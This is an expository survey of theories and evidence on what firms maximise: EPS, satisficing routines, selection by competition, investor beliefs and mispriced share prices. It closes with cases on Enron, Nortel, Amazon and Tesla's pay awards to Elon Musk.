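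The model also accounts for the preference for buybacks over dividends. *max EPS Payout Policy* (Ben-David and Chinco, 2026) notes that both give shareholders the same value, but only a buyback can raise EPS, because a dividend leaves the number of shares unchanged. Suppose a company with an earnings yield of 5% receives an unexpected $200 million. Buying back shares would shift $10 million of next year's profit to the remaining shareholders. If the company has only $115 million of projects that return 6% and must put the rest in government bonds at 3%, keeping the money would earn about $9.5 million, so a manager maximising EPS would buy back shares. With $150 million of such projects, it would earn $10.5 million, so the manager would keep it.

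Ben-David and Chinco (2025), in *Capital Budgeting For EPS Maximizers*, argue that the model explains some investment habits that textbooks discourage. Many managers judge a project by its payback period, the time it takes to earn back its cost. For the project that costs 100 and earns 4.5 a year, this is about 22 years. The company's shares trade at 25 times earnings, so a project with a payback period below 25 years will raise EPS if the company pays for it with new shares. The model also explains why companies invest more when they have cash to hand. Spare cash can lower an EPS maximiser's hurdle rate from 4% or 5% to 3%, but it does not change a project's NPV unless outside money is hard to raise.

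### EPS as a stand-in for value

Managers who watch EPS might still be trying to maximise value. Ben-David and Chinco allow that EPS growth could be a good "second-best proxy for value creation". A manager can look up the company's earnings yield, but calculating NPV requires a discount rate, and two competent analysts may differ on that rate by several percentage points. Checking EPS also helps managers reject many wasteful projects, since a project that earns nothing next year will not raise EPS however the company pays for it. As in Ohlson and Rueangsuwan's valuations, the shortcut depends on next year's profit being representative. It is misleading when a project's income grows much faster or slower than the rest of the company's, or is much riskier.

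The evidence on financing cannot settle whether managers use EPS as a stand-in for value or pursue it for its own sake. Under Modigliani and Miller's assumptions, borrowing more or buying back shares does not change the company's value. A manager who put value first and used EPS only to choose between equally valuable options would therefore borrow and buy back shares just as an EPS maximiser does. Real companies face taxes and bankruptcy costs, so their financing choices do affect value, but often only slightly. The two managers would make different decisions about projects like the one that earns 4.5 a year, which the manager who put value first would reject and the EPS maximiser would accept if the company had spare cash.

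## The view that firms follow routines and competition does the selecting

A manager who maximises EPS still has to know every option open to the company and what each would do to next year's profit. Simon (1978) argues in his Nobel lecture in economics, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, that people in large organisations cannot know this much. Managers have to search for alternatives, can foresee only some of the consequences, and often lack the single consistent scale they would need to compare them. On this view nobody inside the firm maximises anything, whether profit, sales or EPS. If firms behave like profit maximisers anyway, the reason must lie in competition between them.

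### Targets instead of maxima

Simon's alternative is satisficing, in which a decision-maker takes the first option that meets a target. Suppose a firm is selling an old warehouse. Offers arrive one at a time, any amount from 100 to 200 is equally likely, and waiting for another offer costs 2. If the firm already has an offer of *x*, the next one has a (200 − *x*)/100 chance of being better and, if it is better, exceeds *x* by (200 − *x*)/2 on average. The expected gain from waiting is the product of the two, (200 − *x*)²/200, which is more than 2 when *x* is below 180. A maximiser therefore accepts the first offer of at least 180.

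A satisficer with a target of 180 would do the same without knowing the range of offers or doing the sum. In Simon's account, people raise their targets when good options come easily and lower them after a run of bad ones. Simon allows that these adjustments might eventually lead them to the best target, but they can choose long before then.

Targets also help when nobody can measure the real goal. In Milwaukee in the 1930s, Simon studied playgrounds that the school board and the public works department ran together. The heads of the two agencies agreed on the programme's purpose but kept quarrelling over how to divide money between maintenance and play supervision. In textbook economics, they should have spent each dollar where it did more good, but they had no way to measure how much good either activity did. One saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city and the other as a place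 for children to play with adult guidance, so each pursued the part of the goal they could see.

Businesses have the same difficulty with value. As *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation* (2024) points out, a company that has settled on NPV as its overall goal must still decide which measures show progress towards it. Executives tend to notice the problems they have learned to see in their own jobs. Simon and a colleague looked at what executives had named as a company's main problem in a business-school case. Sales executives mostly named a sales problem, and manufacturing executives a problem of internal organisation.

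### The firm as a coalition

Richard Cyert and James March, who worked with Simon at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, turned these ideas into a theory of the whole firm in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They treat the firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others, who stay as long as they get enough out of it. Nobody combines their wishes into a single objective. Departments have separate targets, which may conflict, and the firm deals with them one at a time.

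Suppose a firm makes bicycles for 60 each and pays 15 a month to store each one. It can charge 100 or 90, and keep 80 bicycles in stock or 40. A larger stock brings in more sales because more customers find the model they want. The sales department wants to sell at least 100 bicycles a month, the warehouse staff want to hold no more than 40, and finance wants a monthly profit of at least 2,600.

| Price | Stock | Bicycles sold | Profit | Missed target |
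|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 100 | 2,800 | Stock |
| 100 | 40 | 80 | 2,600 | Sales |
| 90 | 40 | 100 | 2,400 | Profit |
| 90 | 80 | 125 | 2,550 | Stock and profit |

No plan meets all three targets. A profit maximiser would charge 100, keep 80 bicycles in stock and put up with complaints from the warehouse. Cyert and March's firm deals with the most pressing complaint and looks for a remedy close to the problem. If it starts with the most profitable plan, the warehouse complains and the firm cuts its stock to 40. Sales fall to 80, so the sales department cuts the price to 90. Profit falls to 2,400, so the finance department raises the price back to 100, and sales fall again. The firm could alternate between these two prices for years, although its original plan would earn more.

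The cycle ends when a department changes its target. If the warehouse accepts a stock of 80, the firm can choose the most profitable plan. If the sales department lowers its target to 80 bicycles, the firm settles for a profit of 2,600, and if the finance department lowers its target instead, the firm settles for 2,400. Even an outsider who knew the firm's costs and customers perfectly could not predict its price without knowing which department would change its target.

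*Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model* lists four central concepts in the theory, three of which appear in this example. The firm lives with its conflicts without resolving them (quasi-resolution of conflict), looks for new plans only when something goes wrong (problem-driven search), and revises its targets based on experience (organisational learning). The other, uncertainty avoidance, means relying on quick reactions and customary rules, such as a standard markup, instead of long-range forecasts.

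Cyert and March also explain how a firm like this can get through a bad year. In good years its members receive more than it would take to keep them, such as generous budgets or spare staff. Cyert and March call this excess organisational slack. When profits fall, managers look for and find savings that a maximising firm would already have made.

The economist Sidney Winter later combined this picture of the firm with a theory of competition. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls that the Carnegie researchers watched large firms choose prices, output and inputs through standard procedures and local problem-solving, without calculating the best choice. He does not think this is necessarily bad management, since senior managers have other things to attend to. But as a result, the people with the strongest profit motive often do not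 set the prices.

### How competition could do the maximising

Economists had a reply to these findings before most of them were made. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. An economist who knew where the petrol was could have predicted this without assuming that any of the travellers knew.

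The same reasoning can predict how an industry will respond to higher wages even if no firm changes its methods. Suppose one firm uses ten workers and two machines, and a rival uses five workers and eight machines to make the same output, which sells for 160. Each machine costs 10. At a wage of 10, the first firm earns 40 and the rival earns 30. At a wage of 15, the first loses 10 and the rival earns 5. If neither changes its methods, the first will close and the industry will use fewer workers per machine, just as it would if managers had recalculated the most profitable mix of workers and machines.

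Milton Friedman went further in a 1953 essay on method. He argued that firms might act from "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot" (quoted in *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*), but that those whose behaviour happened to match informed profit maximisation would prosper and expand, while the others would shrink. This is the best-known form of the as-if claim.

Alchian made a weaker claim, that a firm needs a positive profit to survive, not the highest possible profit, and only has to do better than its actual rivals. In the same way, the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is jogging. A firm's long survival also doesn't prove that it is well run. Alchian borrows an example in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the two players are level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still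 be playing, and the players in the lead would be there only by luck.

For selection to make firms that follow routines resemble profit maximisers, several conditions have to hold:

- Successful routines must persist and spread. A firm that does well has to keep doing what worked, and either grow or attract imitators. (Firms run by AI systems might meet this condition more easily, because people can copy software exactly.)
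- Firms must vary enough for some of them to be close to the best policy. Competition can choose only among policies that somebody has tried.
- Conditions must change slowly compared with the time it takes for a bad routine to ruin a firm.
- Survival and growth must depend on profit, and not mainly on luck, subsidies or the patience of investors.

Alchian compares imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profit to natural selection, but doubts that trial and error will lead an individual firm to the best policy. A firm that improves in small steps is like a short-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock without reaching the top of the mound. If conditions are also changing, managers cannot tell whether profit rose because of the new policy or despite it.

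Whether the bicycle maker can keep settling for a profit of 2,600 depends on its rivals. It is in no danger if they are equally muddled, but if one of them earns 2,800 and spends the extra 200 a month on expanding or cutting prices, the bicycle maker may have to change or close. Researchers have tried to find out whether real competition is this strict by measuring the profit that firms lose through pricing mistakes.

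### Winter's objections

In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), Winter tested Friedman's argument with simple models of an industry and found that its conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. Richard Nelson and Winter later pointed out that a routine's profitability relative to other routines can change with market conditions. For example, bicycle makers with large inventories may do better than those with small inventories in a boom and worse in a slump. If a long slump comes first, only the firms with small inventories will be left when the boom arrives, although the others would then have been more profitable.

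Selection also tests a routine only in conditions that have occurred. Two firms may charge the same price today but follow rules that would make them react differently if the price of steel doubled. Which rule is better cannot be judged from their profits so far. This weakens Friedman's argument as a way to predict how firms will respond to something new, which is what economists most want to use it for. Even a well-tested routine spreads only if its owner wants to expand or others can copy it. If the best bicycle maker is content with one workshop, firms with worse routines can keep the rest of the market.

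Despite these objections, selection may still work in some cases. Hodgson's *Optimisation and Evolution* (1994) notes that Winter tried to identify when selection would favour maximisers. Winter's *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant* (1971) later proved a theorem about how selection among satisficing firms can produce the textbook competitive outcome.

Winter complains that economists assume firms maximise profit without asking where the assumption holds. Friedman had compared it to the law of falling bodies, which gives good predictions although it ignores air resistance. Simon replies that the law predicts well only when air resistance hardly matters, so its assumption of no air resistance is nearly true in the cases where it works. A physicist can say in advance that the law will work for a cannonball and fail for a feather. Economists would need a similar account of when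 competition is strong enough to make profit maximisation a good approximation.

### A model in which the maximisers fail

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, challenge the idea that profit-maximising firms are the most likely to survive. They define profit as the present value of expected payments to owners, which is the firm's fundamental value. If they had used earnings instead, the best policy would have been never to pay the owners anything, because a larger cash reserve can only postpone failure.

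In the simplest version of the model, a firm's earnings are random and its manager decides only how much to pay out. Earnings go into a reserve, payments to owners come out of it, and the firm fails if the reserve runs out. The result follows in four steps:

1. An extra 1 in the reserve makes failure less likely. This protection is worth a lot when the reserve is nearly empty and less as it grows.
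2. At some level, an extra 1 is worth no more in the reserve than in the owners' pockets. A manager who maximises fundamental value pays out nothing below that level and everything above it.
3. The reserve therefore never rises above this ceiling, however long the firm prospers, and a long enough run of losses can always empty it.
4. The danger does not fade as the firm gets older, so the firm is certain to fail eventually. If the chance of failure were 1% a year, the firm would have a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting five.

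A firm that regularly pays out less than it earns on average is in a different position. Its reserve tends to grow, so the danger shrinks over time. If it earns *m* a year on average with a variance of *s*, pays out a steady *w* that is less than *m*, and starts with a reserve of *y*, the chance that it never fails is

1 − *e*^(−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*s*).

Suppose a firm earns 10 a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20 (a variance of 400), and its owners discount at 5%. The ceiling on the maximiser's reserve is then about 84. The table compares three firms that start with a reserve of 84.

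| Payments to owners | Fundamental value | Chance of never failing |
|---|---|---|
| Everything above the ceiling | 200 | 0% |
| 8 a year | 134 | 57% |
| 5 a year | 94 | 88% |

The cautious firms are safer because they hold back money that their owners would rather have. Dutta and Radner argue that good projects are scarce enough for some founders to choose caution and still find investors. Suppose each of these firms needs 100 from investors, including the reserve. The maximiser offers a value of 2.00 for every 1 invested, and the firm that pays 8 a year offers 1.34. If the least attractive project that still finds funding offers 1.20, the cautious firm can raise the money too.

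Over time, the cautious firms accumulate. In the example, the maximiser lasts about 120 years on average. If one new maximiser starts every year, the number in business will level off at about 120. If one firm that pays 8 a year also starts every year, 57% of those firms will never fail, so after a thousand years there will be about 570 of them. The maximisers' share of all firms therefore keeps falling towards zero.

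This disproves the general claim that selection must favour firms that maximise value, but it has little bearing on the next few decades. If earnings varied half as much, the maximiser in the example would last more than 600 years on average, and no industry stays the same for that long. A takeover could also interrupt the process, because a bidder could buy the firm worth 134, change its payout policy and own one worth 200. Dutta and Radner accept that takeovers might limit hoarding, though costly ones would not end it. They find that if rivals could copy the best project instantly and without limit, investors would fund only maximisers. A firm that can raise new money after a run of losses need not fail, unless each rescue costs more than the last.

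A profit-maximising firm's failure is not necessarily a disaster for its owners, who may already have received large payments that they can invest elsewhere. The most common type of firm may therefore not hold the most wealth. Dutta and Radner mention a related model in which firms that aim to survive come to dominate the population, while the few remaining profit maximisers hold most of the wealth.

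### When selection acts on investors' beliefs

Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, reach a result more favourable to Friedman in a model without the risk of bankruptcy. Each firm can grow only by reinvesting its own revenue, and its owner decides how much to reinvest. Among equally patient owners, those whose firms maximise profit drive out those whose firms consistently earn less. But a firm with a more patient owner can drive out a more profitable one. Suppose one owner earns 10% a year and values next year's spending at 0.95 of this year's, while another earns 12% but values it at 0.92. The more profitable firm eventually disappears because multiplying its growth factor by its owner's patience gives 1.12 × 0.92 = 1.030, which is less than the other firm's 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045.

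Efficient firms can also disappear when prices fluctuate. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two specialised firms each make mainly one of two goods, and two less efficient firms make more of a mixture. The specialists could together produce more of both goods than the other two from the same inputs. But if prices react strongly to output, a specialist that expands after a good year pushes down the price of its main good, and the industry goes through repeated booms and slumps. In some simulations both specialists disappear and only the less efficient firms remain. If the specialists merged, the combined firm would drive out the others.

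Blume and Easley then let people invest in any firm they like. If everyone forecasts correctly, badly run firms never receive any money, so there are none for competition to eliminate. If some investors are wrong, a badly run firm can survive for as long as the people who believe in it have money to invest, so which firms survive depends on which investors keep their money.

Markets favour accurate beliefs under some conditions. Suppose one firm pays off only in hot years, another pays off only in cold years, and 60% of years are hot. Two investors start with equal savings. Each year, the informed one puts 60% into the first firm and the rest into the second, while the misinformed one splits their savings equally. The informed investor's wealth rises by 20% relative to the other's in a hot year (0.6/0.5) and falls by 20% in a cold year (0.4/0.5). After a century with 60 hot years, the informed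 investor has about 7.5 times as much as the other (1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰).

This assumes that both save the same share of their wealth. If the misinformed investor kept 3% more each year, they would end up ahead, because over 100 years the extra saving would multiply their wealth by 1.03¹⁰⁰, or about 19. Incomplete markets can also protect mistaken investors, and Blume and Easley give examples in which these investors grow richer and keep badly run firms going. Even an investor whose beliefs would be correct if everybody shared them may not take over the whole market, because other people's mistakes change the returns. In one example, such an investor takes over only if they start with more than 99.9% of the wealth.

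### Funding by expected growth

Friedman's argument allowed for a firm that loses money but stays in business because outsiders keep adding resources. Many young companies operate this way. Suppose one company earns 10 a year and has flat sales, while another loses 50 a year and doubles its sales. If investors judge companies by expected growth and put 100 a year into the second, it can hire more people and open more offices, and other founders will copy its routines, while the profitable company may stay small.

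Routines spread in this setting when they persuade investors that growth is coming. If investors forecast well and count the cost of growth, this could favour fundamental value more reliably than selection by current profit would. For example, a company that had to fund itself from this year's profit might be unable to afford the research project in the first section. But growth adds to value only when it eventually brings in more than it costs, and investors who ignore the cost will reward firms for selling at a loss.

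Blume and Easley's results do not guarantee that such mistakes will correct themselves. Overoptimistic investors may take a long time to lose their money, and in some cases they never do. A company might raise several rounds of funding before anyone learned whether it could make a profit, and by then rivals that charged enough to cover their costs might have closed.

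## Whether the share price measures future profit, and which firms pursue when they differ

Investors who fund a company for its expected growth rely on a forecast, and a share price combines the forecasts of everyone who trades the share. If the price is a good estimate of the company's fundamental value, raising one also raises the other. Otherwise, managers may have to choose which to raise.

### Three gaps between profit and price

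Suppose a software company spends 100 this year rewriting its main product. The rewrite will bring in cash with a present value of 160, but outside investors cannot see how well it is going and value that cash at only 80. Next year the company launches the product and investors correct their mistake.

| Measure | Effect of the rewrite |
|---|---|
| This year's profit | −100 |
| Fundamental value | +60 |
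| Market value today | −20 |
| Market value after the launch, in today's money | +60 |

This year's profit falls although fundamental value rises, as with the research project in the first section. This would happen even if investors made no mistakes. Market value differs from fundamental value only because investors are misinformed. Their mistake is temporary, so today's price differs from next year's, and the difference matters to any owner who sells before the launch.

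If investors had judged the rewrite correctly, the price would have risen by 60 as soon as the company announced it. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* points out that even shareholders who plan to sell almost immediately would then gain from a long-term investment. Impatient owners are therefore a problem only if the price is wrong or managers can influence it.

Investors clearly look beyond this year's profit, since some loss-making start-ups have high share prices. It is harder to tell whether they forecast well. If a share will pay 1 next year and investors require a return of 10%, it is worth 25 if the payments grow by 6% a year forever and 33 if they grow by 7%. A price that looks a third too high may just reflect slightly more optimism about growth. Economists therefore usually test for mispricing by looking at later returns, because overpriced shares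 should do badly once investors learn the facts.

### A project that only the market likes

In 1996 the economist Jeremy Stein worked out how a rational manager would invest if the market were mistaken. Suppose a project costs 100 and pays 108 next year. Given its risk, the correct discount rate is 10%, so the project is worth 108/1.10, or 98.2, and loses 1.8. But investors underestimate the risk and discount at 5%, so they value the project at 108/1.05, or 102.9, and the company's market value rises by 2.9 when it announces the investment. A manager serving the owners would therefore invest if they will sell today, but not if they will keep their shares.

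When investors discount future profit too heavily, a manager who maximises the current share price invests too little. If the correct discount rate is 10% but investors use 15%, a project that costs 100 and pays 112 a year later adds 1.8 to fundamental value but reduces market value by 2.6.

Most companies have owners of both kinds. Polk and Sapienza (2009), in *The Stock Market and Corporate Investment*, extend Stein's model to a manager who serves the average shareholder. The market overvalues the company's investments by a fraction *α*, the error fades at a rate *p* a year, and shareholders sell at a rate *q* a year. The manager then accepts any project worth at least 1/*γ* for each 1 it costs, where

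*γ* = 1 + *αq*/(*q* + *p*).

The fraction *q*/(*q* + *p*) is how much of the error remains, on average, when a shareholder sells. Suppose the market overvalues investments by 20% and the error shrinks by about 40% a year (*p* = 0.5). If shareholders keep their shares for a year on average (*q* = 1), the manager will spend 100 on a project that is really worth as little as 88. If they keep them for ten years (*q* = 0.1), the project must be worth at least 97.

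A manager who cares only about fundamental value can still take advantage when the market misprices the company's shares. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth 10 each, but the market pays 12. If the company sells ten new shares for 120 and puts the money in safe bonds, the value per share rises to 1,120/110, or 10.18, at the new shareholders' expense. The manager has no reason to put the 120 into a losing project.

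Suppose a company has 100 shares worth 10 each, but the market pays only 8. If the company cannot borrow, it may have to turn down a good project. Selling ten shares to fund a project that costs 80 and is worth 90 would reduce the value per share from 10 to 1,090/110, or 9.91. A manager who wants to protect the value per share will therefore invest more when the share price is high and less when it is low, even without trying to raise the price.

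### Inflated profits that fool nobody

Managers may sacrifice value for the sake of the share price even if investors make no systematic mistakes. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) describes managers who can raise this year's profit at the expense of next year's, for example by cutting customer service. Investors can't see when managers do this, but they know that it happens.

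Suppose a company would naturally earn 100 this year, and investors expect its managers to pull forward another 10 from next year. If the company reports 110, investors subtract 10 and correctly conclude that its natural profit is 100. If it reports 100 without pulling any profit forward, investors still subtract 10 and wrongly conclude that its natural profit is 90. The managers therefore inflate profit to avoid being underrated. Everyone would be better off if managers reported honestly and investors expected them to, but then any one manager could fool investors by inflating profit. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each gain by betraying the other, but both end up worse off than if neither had.

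How much managers sacrifice depends on two things. One is the fraction *s* of their shares that they will sell at today's price. The other is the weight *a* that investors give to this year's profit when forecasting later years. An extra 1 of profit leads investors to expect *a* more every year, which adds *a*/*r* to the price at a discount rate of *r*. The managers receive a fraction *s* of that gain but bear only 1 − *s* of next year's loss. They keep pulling profit forward until the last 1 they gain this year costs the company

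(1 + *r*)/(1 − *s*) × (1 + *sa*/*r*)

next year. With a discount rate of 10%, this gives the following minimum returns on investments that outsiders can't see.

| Fraction of shares sold now | Weight on this year's profit | Minimum return managers require |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 10% |
| 10% | 0 | 22% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 47% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 83% |
| 20% | 0.2 | 93% |

The weight is high when changes in profit usually last and low when they are mostly temporary. In Stein's model it is 0.5 if lasting changes have half the variance of temporary ones, and 0.2 if they have a twentieth. It should be close to zero for a start-up whose future depends on a product it has not yet developed, since this year's profit is a poor guide to profit in later years. Mature companies may therefore be under more pressure to raise current profit than young ones are.

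Like Ben-David and Chinco's EPS maximisers, these managers turn down good projects to raise profit, but they want higher profit only to influence the share price. Stein argues that managers behave worse when they care more about the current price. This contradicts a common view, expressed by Jensen in 1986, that managers are short-sighted partly because they hold too few shares. A greater threat of takeover has the same effect as a larger *s*, because a takeover would force managers to sell at the market price.

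Share prices generally rise when companies announce more investment, but this can happen even if companies invest too little. If managers accept only projects that return at least 47%, shareholders have good reason to welcome the announcement of a new one. The price rises are therefore weaker evidence than they appear for Jensen's inference that managers have no reason to cut investment to please the market.

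Short-sighted behaviour is also hard to find in company accounts. Managers gain little by cancelling a factory, because investors can see it. They gain more by cutting spending that looks like an ordinary cost, or by raising prices and slowly losing customers. Profit margins then widen, which looks like greater efficiency. Stein cites a survey of about 500 large American and Japanese companies in which American executives ranked a rising share price second among nine objectives and Japanese executives ranked it last. The difference fits the model, because Japanese managers faced less danger of a hostile takeover, but a survey cannot show how either group invested.

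### Whether investment follows mistaken prices

To test whether managers invest to please investors who have mispriced the company's shares, researchers need a measure of the mispricing. Polk and Sapienza use accruals, the difference between a company's profit and the cash it has taken in. If a company sells goods on credit, its profit includes the sale before any cash arrives. Managers have some freedom over such entries, and earlier studies had found that companies with unusually high accruals later had poor share returns. This suggests that investors had taken these companies' profits at face value and paid too much for the shares.

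Polk and Sapienza compared accruals with spending on buildings and equipment at American companies from 1963 to 2000. They adjusted for cash flow, for lasting differences between companies, and for Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the book value of its assets, which economists use to measure investment opportunities. When a company's unusual accruals were one standard deviation higher, its investment was higher by about 2% of its capital, or 7% of the average company's investment. Among companies that did not issue shares, the figure was 5%, so cheap money from selling overpriced shares does not explain the whole pattern.

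The pattern was stronger where their model predicts it would be. The link between accruals and investment was almost twice as strong at companies that spent heavily on research, whose value is harder to judge, and about 50% stronger at companies whose shareholders traded more often.

Polk and Sapienza found that companies that invested unusually heavily had lower share returns later. They estimate that a company that invested twice as much as a similar one would have returned about 1.3 percentage points less a year. This relationship appeared mainly among research-heavy companies and those whose shares changed hands often. Polk and Sapienza use the term "catering" for managers making the investments that the market currently overvalues.

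Investment could follow mistaken prices for several reasons, and only one of them requires a manager who is trying to raise today's price.

| Why investment follows a mistaken price | What the manager is trying to raise |
|---|---|
| The market rewards investment, and the manager wants a high price now | Market value |
| Overpriced shares are a cheap source of money | Fundamental value for existing owners |
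| The manager treats the price as information about future demand | Fundamental value |
| The manager is as overoptimistic as investors are | Fundamental value |

Polk and Sapienza doubt that managers were learning from the share price in this case, because managers set accruals themselves and should know when they have inflated their reported profits. They also argue that high accruals don't indicate good opportunities, since companies with high accruals tend to perform worse afterwards. But they accept that no such test can be conclusive, because low later returns might mean that investors regarded the shares as safe rather than that they had overpaid.

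Overoptimism is harder to rule out. A manager who expects a boom may count on customers paying their bills and build too many factories, without trying to impress the market. In *Biased Beliefs, Asset Prices, and Investment*, Alti and Tetlock estimate a model in which people are overconfident and expect trends to continue. It reproduces both the predictable share returns and the behaviour of firms, while versions without these biases, or with efficient investment, do not. On this account, the same biases cause both mispricing and bad investment.

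Managers who learn from share prices can also make mistakes. Dessaint, Foucault and colleagues (2019), in *Noisy Stock Prices and Corporate Investment*, studied how companies react when a competitor's share price falls for reasons unrelated to its prospects. This can happen when savers withdraw money from a mutual fund and the fund has to sell shares in healthy companies, which temporarily lowers their prices. Managers would have reason to respond if they took a competitor's lower price as a sign of falling demand, but not if they wanted only to raise their own company's share price.

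In American data from 1996 to 2011, companies cut investment by 4.3% relative to the average after a fall of one standard deviation in the part of competitors' share prices unrelated to fundamental value. In companies with several divisions, the division whose competitors' prices had fallen in this way received less money than the others. Dessaint and colleagues conclude that a manager who sincerely pursues long-term value can still follow a misleading price.

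The main difficulty is that the measure of noise may pick up real bad news. Wardlaw (2020), in *Measuring Mutual Fund Flow Pressure as Shock to Stock Returns*, shows that the standard calculation of pressure from fund withdrawals accidentally includes the share's actual return in the same quarter. After Wardlaw corrected it, withdrawals caused only a negligible fall in prices, with no recovery afterwards, and many published results disappeared. Findings that depend on this method, including the cuts in investment, are less secure than they first appeared.

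Wang (2024), in *Estimating Investor Demand Elasticity with Endogenous Firm Responses*, uses a different measure of unexpected flows into and out of funds. In data from 2007 to 2021, an unusually large inflow raised the share prices of companies in the funds' portfolios by 1.9%. Those companies then issued new shares worth 0.2% of their assets and invested more. Wang estimates that about 29% of the price rise reflected real improvements that the new money made possible. The remaining distortion seems modest for the economy as a whole, since halving the volatility of these flows would raise productivity by only about 0.07%.

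These studies suggest that mistaken share prices probably affect some investment, but they don't establish that managers generally put the share price ahead of future profit. The evidence for catering is strongest at companies that are hard to value and whose shareholders sell quickly.

### When the shares are worth too much

The tests concern fairly ordinary mispricing. *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* (Jensen, 2004) considers a more extreme case, companies whose shares are so expensive that only luck would let them perform well enough to justify the price. If managers admit this, the price will fall and the board may replace them with someone who promises to do better. Otherwise they must keep up the appearance of growth, through acquisitions, risky projects and eventually fraud.

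Jensen's main example is the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001. Jensen guesses that it was really worth about $30 billion when its market value peaked at $70 billion. The extra $40 billion was a mistake that would have disappeared anyway, but managers destroyed the sound business by trying to defend the inflated share price. They hid debts in partnerships and exaggerated the prospects of new ventures, which damaged the reputation for honesty that Enron's trading business depended on.

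Takeovers and share-based pay, the usual remedies when managers don't serve shareholders, work badly when a company is overvalued. Nobody can profit by buying such a company and correcting its price, and managers paid in shares have more to lose from telling the truth about its value. Jensen (2005) accepts that there is no simple solution.

Acquisitions provide some evidence on a larger scale. Jensen cites a study by Sara Moeller and colleagues, who found that companies making acquisitions from 1998 to 2001 lost $240 billion of market value in the three days around their announcements, compared with $4.2 billion in the whole of the 1980s. Most of the loss came from 87 deals in which the buyers had high market values relative to their assets and paid mainly in shares. These buyers lost $2.31 of market value for every dollar they spent. Overpaying alone could have lost them at most that dollar,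 which suggests that the deals also made investors doubt what the buyers themselves were worth.

Some of these deals may still have served the buyers' existing shareholders. Suppose a company has 100 shares that are worth 10 each but trade at 20. It buys a business with 15 new shares, which the seller accepts at their market price of 300 in total. If the business is really worth 200, the company appears to have overpaid by 100. But its value per share rises from 10 to 1,200/115, or 10.43, because it paid with shares worth only half their price. The existing shareholders would break even if the business were worth 150. A manager pursuing fundamental value might therefore make acquisitions that look overpriced.

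This defence fails if the business turns out to be worth almost nothing. The telecoms company Nortel spent more than $33 billion on 19 companies between 1997 and 2001, often paying in shares. After its share price fell by 95%, it wrote off most of the purchases and closed down much of what it had bought. Jensen takes this as evidence that Nortel was destroying value all along. Its managers may have believed the same forecasts as their investors, in which case they were pursuing fundamental value but misjudged it badly.

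### Amazon's preference for future cash

Amazon committed itself to fundamental value in its 1997 shareholder letter. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, wrote that if the company had to choose between making its accounts look good and "maximizing the present value of future cash flows", it would "take the cash flows". Amazon's *Corporate governance* page repeats the promise.

Amazon's later record fits a company that spent heavily for years rather than maximising each year's profit. It lost $1.4 billion in 2000, made its first annual profit in 2003 and made a small loss again in 2014. It reported net income of $21.3 billion for 2020, according to its letter for that year, and operating income of $68.6 billion for 2024.

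Amazon's record also fits other objectives. In the 1997 letter, Amazon promised bold investments where it saw a good chance of "gaining market leadership advantages". A manager pursuing growth or sales might make the same investments. Amazon's revenue rose from $89 billion to $638 billion in the ten years to 2024. For much of its history, investors were happy to pay for growth, so a manager who cared only about the share price could have made many of the same choices.

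The best chance to tell whether Amazon was pursuing future profit or a higher share price came when investors changed their minds about the company. Its share price fell by more than 90% between the end of 1999 and the autumn of 2001. In January 2001 it announced 1,300 job cuts and set a target of reaching an operating profit, by its own definition, by the end of the year. This suggests that investors' opinion affected its decisions, but Amazon also had large debts and shrinking access to new money, so it would have had to save cash whatever it was trying to maximise.

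Amazon's strategy looks better in hindsight than it could have at the time. The online toy shop eToys also lost money pursuing growth, and it went bankrupt in 2001. If Amazon had failed too, the same letter would read like an excuse for losses. Amazon's eventual profits show that investing was profitable, but not that Bezos estimated the present value correctly or chose the plan with the highest present value.

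A single year's cash flow is also an unreliable guide to present value. Amazon reports that its operating income rose by 86% in 2024, while its free cash flow (the cash left after investment), adjusted for equipment leases, rose only from $35.5 billion to $36.2 billion. Spending on data centres reduces free cash flow at once but reduces profit gradually over the equipment's life. Investors cannot tell from either figure whether the new data centres will earn back their cost.

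### Tesla's awards to Elon Musk

Tesla ties its chief executive's pay directly to market value. Its 2018 and 2025 awards to Elon Musk are each divided into 12 parts. To earn each part, Musk has to raise the company's market value to a set level and meet an operating goal. Most of the operating goals concern adjusted EBITDA, which is profit before interest, tax, depreciation, amortisation and the cost of paying people in shares.

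| | 2018 award | 2025 award |
|---|---|---|
| Market value required | $100 billion to $650 billion | $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion |
| Highest adjusted EBITDA goal | $14 billion | $400 billion |
| Other operating goals | Revenue | Vehicles, driving-software subscriptions, robotaxis and robots |
| Legal history | A Delaware judge cancelled it in January 2024, and the state's Supreme Court restored it in December 2025 | Shareholders approved it in November 2025 |

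The judge had found that Musk controlled the board's process for setting the 2018 award. The Supreme Court restored the award because cancelling it would have left Musk unpaid for six years of work. By the time of the 2025 award, Tesla had moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas and adopted a bylaw that lets only shareholders with at least 3% of the shares sue on the company's behalf. Meridian (2025) reports that more than 75% of the votes cast supported the new award.

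The first award shows that market value can be very high while profit is still small. Tesla's market value passed $650 billion in December 2020, a year in which the company earned about $0.7 billion. Its profits later grew a great deal. In defending the award, Tesla contrasted its loss in 2017 with its net income in 2023, but acknowledged in a note that the 2023 figure included a one-off tax benefit of $5.93 billion that brought in no cash.

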